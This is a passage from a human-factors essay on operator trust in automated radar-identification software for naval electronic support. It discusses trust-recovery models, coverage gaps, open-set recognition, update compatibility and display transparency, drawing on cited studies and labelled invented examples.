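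A machine's failure at a task people find easy is a poor guide to how it will do on harder ones, because what is hard for a person may be easy for software and the reverse. The inference is natural because someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do algebra. An experienced operator might recognise a common radar by its sound while the console shows it as "unknown", yet the same console may be separating overlapping pulse trains that no human could untangle.

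The operator in this example also sees a biased sample of the software's performance. A human can check only the easy cases, so the operator can see when the software fails on them, but its successes on hard cases look like any other symbol. Even an operator who weighs every observation fairly could trust the software too little.

### How quickly trust comes back

A simple rule shows why trust can take so long to recover from one failure. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, a failure removes 30% of it, and each success closes 5% of the remaining gap to 1. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

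If trust starts at 0.90, one failure reduces it to $0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.63$. The gap to 1 is then 0.37, and after $n$ successes it is $0.37 \times 0.95^n$. Trust returns to 0.90 when the gap shrinks to 0.10. The gap is still 0.103 after 25 successes and falls to 0.098 after 26, so trust takes about 26 successes to recover from one failure. The automation therefore has to be right about 96% of the time (26 in 27) for trust to keep returning to 0.90.

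Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a more careful rule to real people. They used data from 39 participants who steered four simulated drones while also looking for threats, with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each participant did 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. The model keeps two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experience and $\beta$ for bad, and predicts trust as

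$$\hat{t} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

A success adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$. Guo and Yang estimated these weights separately for each person and found that $w^f$ was larger for most people, meaning that a failure counted for more than a success.

This comparison of the two rules uses $w^s = 20$ and $w^f = 50$, the values in one of Guo and Yang's plots. The starting totals are invented. The new operator starts with $\alpha = 90$ and $\beta = 10$, and the experienced operator starts with $\alpha = 900$ and $\beta = 100$.

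| | Simple rule | Guo and Yang, new operator | Guo and Yang, experienced operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trust after one failure | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.90 | 26 | 23 | 23 |

The rules give nearly the same fall in trust for the new operator, but the simple rule badly overstates it for the experienced one, because its result depends only on the current level of trust and not on the number of earlier trials. Under Guo and Yang's model, recovery takes 23 successes in both cases, since an experienced operator's trust also rises less with each success.

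The simple rule also never settles. If the automation is right 90% of the time, trust under the simple rule averages 0.60 and keeps swinging, with every failure removing another 30%. In Guo and Yang's model the swings shrink with experience, and for automation with reliability $r$, trust approaches

$$\frac{r w^s}{r w^s + (1-r) w^f}$$

With the weights above and $r = 0.9$, this is about 0.78. If we read the trust scale as a probability (which is debatable, since people were rating an attitude), this operator will undertrust the automation no matter how much experience they gain.

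On average, the model's predictions differed from people's own ratings by 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. This is a good fit, but it relied on each person's actual ratings from the first ten trials and one in every ten after that. With one in 25, the error rose to 0.085. Some people also didn't fit the model's assumptions. The trust of some swung widely throughout, and four participants almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did.

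Both rules count expected and surprising failures the same way, so they omit the effect described at the start of this section. Under either rule, ten known confusions reduce trust as much as ten surprises. A designer could give surprising failures more weight, but would first have to estimate that weight from data on operators.

A bigger problem for electronic support is that both rules assume the person learns at once whether the automation was right, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. Suppose the software makes ten errors during a watch, and the operator notices two of them but also mistakes three correct changes for errors. The operator then counts five failures, only two of which are real, and misses the other eight errors. Trust will depend on the number of surprises, which may have little to do with the number of errors.

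### When a loss of trust is justified

A loss of trust is justified if the automation performs worse in that situation than the operator had believed, and trust falls only to the level its performance warrants. The loss is unjustified if trust falls below that level, or if the operator also loses trust in functions that the fault doesn't affect. One surprise can easily cause both kinds of loss.

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) describes an experiment on how distrust spreads. Each of the 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. The students could check a label by looking at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Half the groups knew each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every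 response.

Without this information, students who had the inaccurate drone trusted and checked all four about equally. Lower trust was justified for the faulty drone, but not for the other three, which had made no mistakes. With the information, students' trust followed each drone's actual accuracy much more closely. Their performance improved less, so knowing which drone to trust only partly helped them use it well.

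In the pasteurisation experiments, by contrast, the failure of one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent controllers. Perhaps distrust spreads when people can't locate the fault. Plant operators may be able to see more easily which controller caused a problem, whereas the uninformed students had to work it out from occasional photographs.

Whether distrust of one function should spread to others depends on what they share. A gap in the emitter library affects one name and is no reason to doubt the rest. A sorting error in a crowded band could affect every symbol there, because they all depend on the same grouping of pulses, so it is reasonable for an operator to become wary of them all. Either fault can appear on the screen as a single wrong name.

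### Reading trust from what operators do

Parasuraman and Riley use "disuse" for using automation too little and "misuse" for relying on it too much. Lee and See give examples of both. Workers in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the navigation system malfunctioned and the crew accepted its output for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground.

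The same behaviour can be sensible or mistaken, depending on how good the automation is and what else the operator could do:

| What the operator does | Sensible if | Mistaken if |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the function off or ignores it | The operator does better without it | The fault was rare or lay elsewhere, and working without the function is worse |
| Checks every result | Errors are common and the check can expose them | Errors are rare, or the check depends on the same faulty data |
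| Accepts results unexamined | The function is more accurate than any check there is time for | The function has become unreliable, and the operator hasn't noticed or is too busy to act |

A log of button presses can't show whether a loss of trust was justified. It may not even show how much the operator trusts the automation.

Some evidence links trust and use. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, had 28 people direct simulated drones to survivors of a tornado. Participants could inspect the flight paths the system suggested, accept one without looking, or reject them all unseen. The suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without notice. Participants were more likely to act as if they trusted the system when they reported high trust.

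Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found no link between trust in automation and use of it. In this US Army study, 17 military aviators handled four simulated tasks at once, in trials of about five minutes. They could turn on automation for any task, and the system also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% reliable in the others. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation, nor their trust after each trial, nor the automation's reliability predicted how much they used it.

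The task itself mattered much more. Across 68 trials, four per aviator, the aviators turned on the automation unprompted in 59 for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring the system. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. An operator who accepts everything may therefore be overloaded rather than trusting, which is a reason to be careful with the last row of the table.

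Longer use of the automation was associated with better scores but did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring it. If so, checking the automation can use up much of the effort it is supposed to save.

With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. The aviators may also have found 70% good enough, or been unable to tell it from 90% in five minutes. The study is decent evidence that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what operators do, but it doesn't show that trust has no influence on use.

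### Without an outside view

Larger differences in accuracy do change trust, at least when people learn the correct answer. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, from which they directed four uncrewed aircraft. In each of four missions, the system combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score for whether each of five contacts was real or a decoy. Participants could open the individual readings behind a score, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right.

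Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions with mostly accurate recommendations and 2.37 in the two with mostly inaccurate ones. Participants also followed the recommendations more often when they were mostly accurate. The start of a mission seemed to matter most. Trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through, but it appeared to reset when a new mission began.

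If first impressions last this long, an early surprise could lower an operator's trust for the rest of a watch. But the mission that started well also had more accurate recommendations overall (three of five, against two of five in the mission that started badly), so the start may not fully explain the result. The accuracy patterns for two of the missions also differ between the paper's design table and its results. CAE USA, which employs both authors, funded the work. The overall effect of accuracy on trust is large and unsurprising, but the effect of first impressions needs to be replicated.

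An electronic support operator does not get the reports after each decision. Suppose the software has labelled a symbol as a fishing boat's navigation radar and suddenly relabels it as a warship's. The software may have corrected an earlier mistake, in which case the operator has less reason to doubt the symbol than before. It may have just made a mistake, or it may have merged the fishing boat's pulses with those of a warship in the same direction, so that both labels are partly right.

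The operator can't tell whether the new name is a correction or a mistake by checking the rest of the display. The software may have computed the name and the steady bearing that seems to support it from the same group of pulses, and if that group is wrong, both can be wrong. Independent evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a lookout, another ship's sensors or a later review of the recording, and it may arrive hours afterwards or never. Until it does, the operator can judge the change by little except how odd it looked, and a correction can look as odd as a mistake.

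## Making coverage uniform, or showing where it stops

An operator who sees a fishing boat's symbol change to a warship's could better judge the change if they knew how well the software distinguishes fishing-boat radar from warship radar. Universality means that the software works about equally well in every case the operator expects it to cover, so a single rule of thumb is enough. Without it, the operator has to remember the exceptions, which people tend to forget.

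### Why operators drop the exceptions

The 2002 paper by Cook and colleagues gives the example of an aviation collision-avoidance system, which sends out radio queries and displays the aircraft whose transponders reply. An aircraft without a working transponder never appears. According to the paper, pilots watch the display and neglect the aircraft it cannot show.

The paper gives no count of how often this happens, but it is easy to see why it would. "The display shows the traffic" is a simpler rule than "the display shows the traffic that has a working transponder", and on most flights both rules give the same prediction. Every uneventful flight seems to confirm the simpler rule, and nothing on the screen reminds the pilot of the exception. Rushby's table comparison allows a mental model to omit a detail only if the omission never leads to a wrong prediction, but operators also omit details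 whose omission rarely does.

Some exceptions are easier to remember than others. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people worked with a simulated AI assistant that made mistakes on certain objects, such as blue squares. It was easier for them to learn where the assistant failed when fewer features defined its failures and when the failures were not random. A designer who can't remove an exception should therefore try to define it by one or two things the operator can see. An operator can probably learn that a system is unreliable below a certain frequency, but a warning that it is unreliable when two pulse trains have similar intervals is not much use to someone who never sees the pulses.

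### Measuring each case separately

Designers can look for exceptions before operators meet them:

1. List the cases operators expect the function to cover.
2. Measure its performance in each case.
3. Where performance is poor, widen the function until it copes, narrow it so that it no longer attempts the case, or keep it and mark the boundary.

The list has to come from operators, because a specification records only what the designers intended. People infer coverage from the few cases they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) surveyed people on how one answer from a language model changed what they expected of it on another question. One respondent wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". An operator might assume that a console that identifies one manufacturer's navigation radar will also identify that manufacturer's next model. Designers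 can show operators a few signals that the system handled well, ask which others they would now expect it to handle, and add those to the list.

The list should include conditions as well as types of radar. *BladeSEI* trained networks to tell apart 12 software-defined radios transmitting radar pulses. When the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise, the best network had an average F1 score above 0.98 across the radios. When signal and noise were equally strong, performance fell towards random guessing. Saying that this network "identifies individual transmitters" would be fair for the stronger signal but misleading for the weaker one.

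An average can easily hide a weak case. In this invented example, a system identifies five classes of signal:

| Class | Share of traffic | Identified correctly | Right names per 1,000 signals | Wrong names per 1,000 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 99% | 396 | 4 |
| B | 30% | 98% | 294 | 6 |
| C | 20% | 96% | 192 | 8 |
| D | 8% | 80% | 64 | 16 |
| E | 2% | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| All | 100% | 95.2% | 952 | 48 |

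The 95.2% average is accurate but barely reflects performance on class E, which the system gets wrong more often than right. Even if accuracy on E fell to zero, the average would drop only to 94.6%.

Published results are usually averages too. *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning* (2025) reports a network that classified 50 radar emitters with 97% accuracy. If all 50 were equally common in the test, the network could have reached 97% while getting one emitter wrong every time and scoring 99% on the other 49.

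Ordinary traffic contains too few examples of rare classes to measure the system's accuracy on them reliably. A thousand recorded signals would include about 20 from class E. If the system classified six of those correctly, its true accuracy on the class could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. Testers need to collect a similar number of signals from every class, then weight the results by each class's share of traffic.

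They also need to test each case more than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, tests whether general AI models answer consistently. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given four tries they solved at least one question in every family. When the researchers required success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best model reached 92.4%.

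Part of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time, but it still affects users. The results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one model had got wrong. Models also made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

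A signal classifier is a much narrower system, but its operators also see repeated answers to nearly the same question. Suppose the software re-identifies a radar every few seconds and is right 97% of the time (an invented figure), with independent errors. Over 20 identifications, the symbol has a 46% chance of showing a wrong name at least once. A test that scores each radar once would record 97% accuracy but would not show how often the name changes between identifications.

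### Widening, narrowing or marking

Widening the function is the best repair when it works. For class E, that might mean recording more examples or improving the sorting done before identification. But some classes may differ too little in anything the receiver measures for any amount of extra data to separate them.

Designers can also narrow the function by having it give a less specific name. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, 2026) describes networks trained to classify a signal at three levels. For a drone, these were whether it was a drone at all, which model it was, and whether it was flying or hovering. The baseline network got the first level right almost every time. But it labelled a flying DJI Air 2S as flying only 41.5% of the time and as hovering 50.9% of the time.

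The network named the right model in 92.4% of these cases, the sum of those two figures. A system that reported only "DJI Air 2S", and not what the drone was doing, would therefore be fairly dependable. The broader name works because most of the errors stayed within that category. It would not have helped if the network had confused flying drones with radars.

When no broader name is useful, the system can report "not identified". If it did this for every signal in classes D and E in the five-class example, it would name 900 of the 1,000 signals and get 882 of those right, or 98%. The purpose of universality is roughly to let an operator treat all names alike, and an operator could reasonably do that with the names that remain.

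This calculation assumes that the system can tell when a signal belongs to D or E, which it was bad at. Suppose the designers suppress only the names D and E, so that "not identified" appears whenever the system would have given one of them. If the system had been mistaking D and E signals for A, B or C, those 30 wrong names stay on the screen. The 18 wrong names among the A, B and C signals also stay, assuming those signals were confused with one another. The system now names 930 signals and gets 882 right, which is 94.8%. The operator sees the same 48 wrong names as before, but 70 fewer correct ones.

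Before withholding a name, designers therefore need to tabulate the true class of each test signal against the name the system gave it, to see which classes it confuses. They should also count the right names they would lose. Even with perfect recognition of both classes, withholding names for class D would remove 16 wrong names and 64 right ones, while for class E it would remove 14 wrong names and 6 right ones. On these counts, it makes more sense to keep naming D and mark the name as doubtful, though the answer could change depending on how serious each error is. Marking a boundary also works only if the operator notices it at the right moment, which depends on the display.

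### Signals unlike anything in the library

Operators will encounter some signals that belong to none of the classes the designers measured. A conventional classifier has to choose from a fixed list, so it mislabels a radar that was never in its training data as one of the types on that list. Open-set recognition aims to make the classifier reject such signals instead.

Al-Jarrah and Alsusa's method shows how this can work:

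1. Train a network on the known classes. In the process, it learns to turn each signal into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space, with signals of the same class close together.
2. Stop the training, run the known signals through the network again, and record where their points fall.
3. Describe the occupied regions with a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
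4. For each new signal $z$, compute a score $s(z)$ that rises as the point gets further from the clouds. If $s(z)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, report the signal as unknown. Otherwise, classify it as usual.

They fit one such detector to the points and another to the network's raw scores for each class, then combine the two.

The method works only if new signals land away from the old ones, which they may not always do. A network trained to separate known radars learns the features that distinguish them and can disregard everything else. If a new radar differs from a known one mainly in a feature the network doesn't use, its point falls inside the known radar's cloud, and the operator sees the known radar's name with no warning that it may be wrong.

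A stricter threshold catches more new radars but also labels more known ones as unknown, and known ones are usually far more common. As an invented example, suppose 20 of every 1,000 signals come from new radars, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 18 new signals and 49 known ones, so only about a quarter of the "unknown" symbols are new radars. An operator who learns this from experience may start to ignore the label.

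Rejection also tends to get harder as the share of unfamiliar classes grows. Wen, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Open-set specific emitter identification based on CNN-FAN*, tested a method on WiSig, an open dataset that contains no radar signals. They used an index called openness to measure how unfamiliar the test was. Their method recognised 95% of signals correctly at an openness of 0.057 and 84% at 0.184. A system that did well in familiar waters could therefore do noticeably worse where operators would need it most, in a region where more of the transmitters are new to it.

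Even a well-chosen threshold may fail when the receiver changes. Every receiver slightly distorts the signals it records, so moving the software to another receiver shifts the points but not the clouds. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) warns that existing rejection methods may become unreliable when moved to another receiver, and notes that researchers have mostly tested them on a single receiver or under weak changes. A navy that sets the threshold in a laboratory should recheck it on each ship.

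Researchers also cannot test a system on signals that nobody has recorded. Instead, they usually hold back some known classes and treat them as unknown, which measures how well the system separates familiar things from one another. *OSCJC* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some new types of jamming may appear only in wartime. Results on held-back classes probably overstate how well a system would handle those types.

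Unfamiliarity also differs from ordinary doubt. When a known radar is too faint to identify, the right response is to wait for a better signal, whereas a new radar should be recorded and reported. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, built a classifier of radar pulses that withholds a name when its uncertainty is too high. They tested it against noise but not against new classes. On one synthetic dataset, its recall (the share of pulses it named correctly) was 86.4% across all pulses and 95.0% across the 80% it was surest about.

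From these figures, roughly half of the names the system withheld would have been right. That may be acceptable, but Rabie and colleagues used one threshold for signals of every strength, so most of the withheld names were presumably for weak signals. An operator who hears that the system "names 80% of pulses" might expect that rate everywhere and get a much lower one for distant ships.

### Updates that break what operators have learned

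A designer who improves the software after operators have learned its weak spots can make their knowledge wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' main experiment, paid online workers decided whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an assistant called Marvin. A worker who accepted a recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Alternatively, the worker could have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average:

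$$0.80 \times 4 - 0.20 \times 16 = 0$$

Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin made no new kinds of error. For example, if it had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, it also failed on objects it had previously got right.

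The first kind of update improved the workers' results. After the second kind, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust it. This happened even though they saw the outcome of every decision and could start relearning at once. An electronic support operator rarely gets that feedback, so the harm could last much longer.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

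$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Researchers trained two types of model to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right. Most updates are much smaller than a 25-fold increase in data, so they should score better, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

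Their remedy is to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for errors, $D$ is an extra penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of $D$. Raising $\lambda_c$ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

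*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended this by tailoring the update to each user, because users have seen different cases. Giving each user the most suitable variant improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the results varied widely, and some variants made the trade-off worse on average. The approach also looks like a poor fit for a ship, where operators take turns at the same console and compare information with operators at other consoles. Two of them could get different names for the same radar.

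An emitter library is usually a database rather than a trained model, but updating it can cause the same problem. If someone adds an entry for a new radar that resembles an old one, some signals that used to match the old entry will match the new one instead. Designers can check for this by running both versions of the library on a fixed set of recordings with known answers. In an invented example, the old version names 900 of 1,000 recordings correctly and the new one names 930, fixing 70 errors and introducing 40. The compatibility score is 860/900, or about 0.96. If all 40 new errors involve one radar whose identification operators have trusted for years, they need to know before their next watch.

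The compatibility score also counts a repair as pure improvement, even when the repair causes harm. If a technician fixes a direction finder that always read five degrees too far to the right, operators who haven't been told will keep correcting for the error, and their bearings will be too far to the left. A useful list of changes therefore includes every answer that differs between the two versions, even those that are now right, and groups them by type of radar.

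### Systems that learn in service

Some proposed electronic-warfare systems would update themselves. In the industry, a "cognitive" system is one that assesses the situation, makes decisions and learns. In Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, Karen Haigh, who wrote a book on the subject, argues that people are too quick to rule out letting AI make decisions in the field, because a new emitter can be lethal in less than a minute. A library update prepared ashore would not arrive in that time.

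When a system learns during a watch, the operator gets no notice that it has changed. It could give the same signal one name in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the operator's experience from the morning would no longer apply.

It helps to separate learning something new from revising something old. Neural networks tend to do both at once, since training on new classes can overwrite what they learned about earlier ones. Rabie and colleagues prevent this by reserving part of the network for each set of classes. After training on one set, they remove the least important connections, freeze the rest, and use the freed connections to train on the next set. Later training can use the frozen connections but can't change them, so the network's outputs for the earlier set stay the same.

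This comes close to a compatibility score of 1 for the old classes. But Rabie and colleagues scored each set separately, with the matching part of the network switched on. A pulse from an unknown ship has no label to indicate which part to use, so the results don't show how often old and new classes would be confused with each other.

The system could add new emitters immediately under provisional names, which would address much of Haigh's concern about speed. It could hold changes to existing names until a fixed time, such as the change of watch, when someone could run the recorded test set and tell the incoming operators what had changed. This would delay some corrections, and the delay may be unacceptable when an existing name is dangerously wrong.

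### Easy to model, or complex enough to teach

The 2002 paper recommends automation that operators can model easily, but it also argues that more complex systems produce better-trained operators. If that were true in general, making a system easier to model would leave its operators worse trained.

The cockpit studies by Sarter and Woods and by Mauro and colleagues give the argument little support. Experienced pilots were not much better than less experienced ones at understanding the automation's harder cases, so working with a complex system evidently doesn't teach people how it works.

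The claim is more plausible in a weaker form, that a complex system may force a navy to select its operators more carefully and train them for longer. IEEE AESS's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare (EW) as a Training Aid*, the abstract of a talk, makes the related prediction that learning systems may increase the need for highly skilled people as humans move to higher-level work. But a greater need for skilled people doesn't mean a navy will have them. And if the longer training is what improves operators, a navy could give the same training on a simpler system.

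An obviously complicated system may also keep people wary, while a simple display may encourage them to rely on a simple rule. The collision-avoidance example fits this idea, but the problem there is that the display looks more complete than it is. Making its logic more complicated would not make it show the missing aircraft.

Distinguishing a machine's internal complexity from the number of rules an operator needs to predict it removes much of the conflict. The software that separates overlapping pulse trains can be very complex if "one symbol means one radar" holds nearly everywhere. The MD-88's altitude logic, by contrast, fits in a small table and still misled a captain. Designers should therefore try to reduce the rules and exceptions that operators have to know, and use the training time this saves to teach the ones that remain. To test the paper's claim directly, researchers would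 have to train two groups for the same number of hours, one on a simple system and one on a complex system, and ask both to predict what their system will do in unfamiliar cases.

### Predictable to the operator and not to the enemy

The paper also calls for behaviour that the operator can predict and the enemy cannot. These goals can be compatible, because predictability depends on what the observer knows. Someone with a cipher key can read a message that looks random to everyone else. Similarly, if operators help set the automation's rules, as the paper proposes, they know something the enemy doesn't.

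The conflict is mild for electronic support alone, because the equipment transmits nothing and an enemy can learn about its decisions only from what the ship does next. It is sharper for equipment that reacts visibly, because an enemy who watches enough reactions can work out a fixed rule.

The obvious defence is to change the rules often, but operators then have to learn each change too. As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they may go on acting on the old rules, and changes frequent enough to confuse an enemy could also confuse them. One way to limit this is to switch between a few rehearsed rule sets and show the operator which one is active. The operator then has to learn the sets only once, while the enemy has to work out both the sets and which one is active. However, the active set is effectively a mode, so this brings back the risk of mode errors.

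Letting operators write the rules also creates problems. The person on watch may not be the one who wrote them, and someone who moves to another ship may find that the same console behaves differently there. Two sensible rules can also interact in ways neither author foresaw, so a new set needs the same table comparison as the designers' logic. Operators can't set the internal weights of a learned classifier, but they can decide which symbols it may rename without their approval and how high its confidence must be before it assigns a name. Those choices cover much of what they need to predict.

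## Choosing how much the automation shows, and when

An operator who has decided which symbols the software may rename still needs to see when it renames one, and why. In their 2002 paper, Cook and colleagues proposed letting operators see as much detail as they want. No screen could show everything at once, because the software makes many choices for every symbol. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and the operator's wishes may not be the best guide.

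### Three levels for one ambiguous signal

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides what a display can show into three levels, modelled on the three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the automation's current state, goals and planned actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely that is, and how uncertain the prediction is.

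For the symbol that changed from a fishing boat's radar to a warship's, the display might show the following (the times and percentages are invented):

| Level | Text on the display |
|---|---|
| 1. State and plan | Warship radar. Renamed from fishing-boat radar at 10:42. Next check at 10:44. |
| 2. Reasoning | Pulse timing now fits the warship entry best, fishing-boat entry second. Software combined two groups of pulses on this bearing at 10:42. |
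| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | Warship only 55%, both vessels 30%, fishing boat only 15%. Bearing known, range unknown. Two more minutes of signal should settle the name. |

At level 1, an operator who looked away for a moment learns that the name has changed, but gets no help judging whether the software has corrected a mistake or made one. Level 2 shows that the software combined two groups of pulses just as it changed the name, so there may be two vessels on that bearing. If the display had shown that a longer recording improved the match, a correction would be more likely. At level 3, the operator learns whether waiting will probably help.

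Operators don't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that Levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. In this example, knowing that there could be two vessels is probably more important to an operator with ten seconds to spare than knowing how the software grouped the pulses.

In the model, transparency also doesn't always increase trust, which should fall if a display reveals that the automation is unreliable. Chen and colleagues expect operators to have more to read when a display gives more information. Designers can partly offset this by having the software do the calculations and by combining related facts in one graphic.

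*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) includes the automation's past performance and potential limitations in Level 3. For the renamed symbol, this could be a note that the software has often confused these two radars when their signals overlap. The note would help the operator decide how much to trust the percentages.

### What people did with the extra information

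In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, all adjusted for conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

For half the missions, the display showed little more than how heavily the adviser weighted each factor. For the other half, it also showed bar charts of the adviser's calculations, with a symbol for each condition they included. If the calculations left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart.

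With the charts, students decided faster and reported less workload and more trust. They also got better overall at telling good advice from bad, by about a third of a standard deviation, because they accepted correct advice more often. They didn't reject wrong advice any more often, and that improvement would matter more to an operator whose main worry is an error that nobody notices.

Even this benefit may not carry over fully to electronic support. The students could compare the chart with the map, and they learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. An electronic support operator has no map that shows the pulses the software missed. A designer can provide a partial substitute, such as a plot of the unsorted pulses or a count of those the software rejected as noise, but it can include only pulses that the receiver recorded.

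About half the students also saw the adviser's confidence level. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. This information had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did use it. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice, and they took longer to decide.

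The labels were of limited use because they could help only by showing which advice deserved a closer look. A student who couldn't check the advice at all would do best to accept it in both cases, since 60% is still better than even.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information did help pilots deal with icing. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time and high-confidence advice 89%. If, for illustration, both kinds were equally common and there were only two possible answers, a pilot who accepted all the advice would be right 57% of the time, while one who rejected only the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time.

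A confidence figure is most useful when some values would change what the operator does. In electronic support, that might mean waiting for more pulses or asking another console. If the operator would act the same way at 60% and at 90%, the figure only gives them more to read.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret the output of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and input data. More information improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload, and it kept the navigators' understanding from getting worse in complex traffic. But when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer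 to understand what the system had decided and planned. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion to leave out Level 2, the system's reasoning, when time is short.

The benefit of transparency may also depend on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of local automation, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems, and the crews seemed to benefit. In the third, the automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

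Several things differed between these experiments, so it's hard to say which of them mattered. A controller has a few states that a display can show, whereas automation that carries out a procedure makes a series of decisions that a crew has to keep track of while also watching the plant. Electronic support has both kinds of automation. Showing how a system sorts, names and ranks a hundred emitters is harder than showing the state of an alarm.

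### An Army study that favoured showing less

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In this US Army study, 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, did four simulated tasks at once. They responded to warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a moving target and kept fuel tanks near a set level. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress, and automated tasks or returned them to the aviator based on that estimate.

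Each aviator worked through four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of display and handoff. The transparent display had an extra panel with the workload estimate, the thresholds for switching automation on or off, and controls for adjusting how the system made decisions. The opaque display had only the automation switches. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the software transferred tasks without the aviator's approval.

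Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and made multitasking less efficient, while the opaque display gave better comprehension and projection. They found that trust depended mainly on whether handoffs were voluntary. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default in operations, and transparent displays only during training, in quieter periods or at the operator's request.

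The averages they publish don't fully support this:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
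| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

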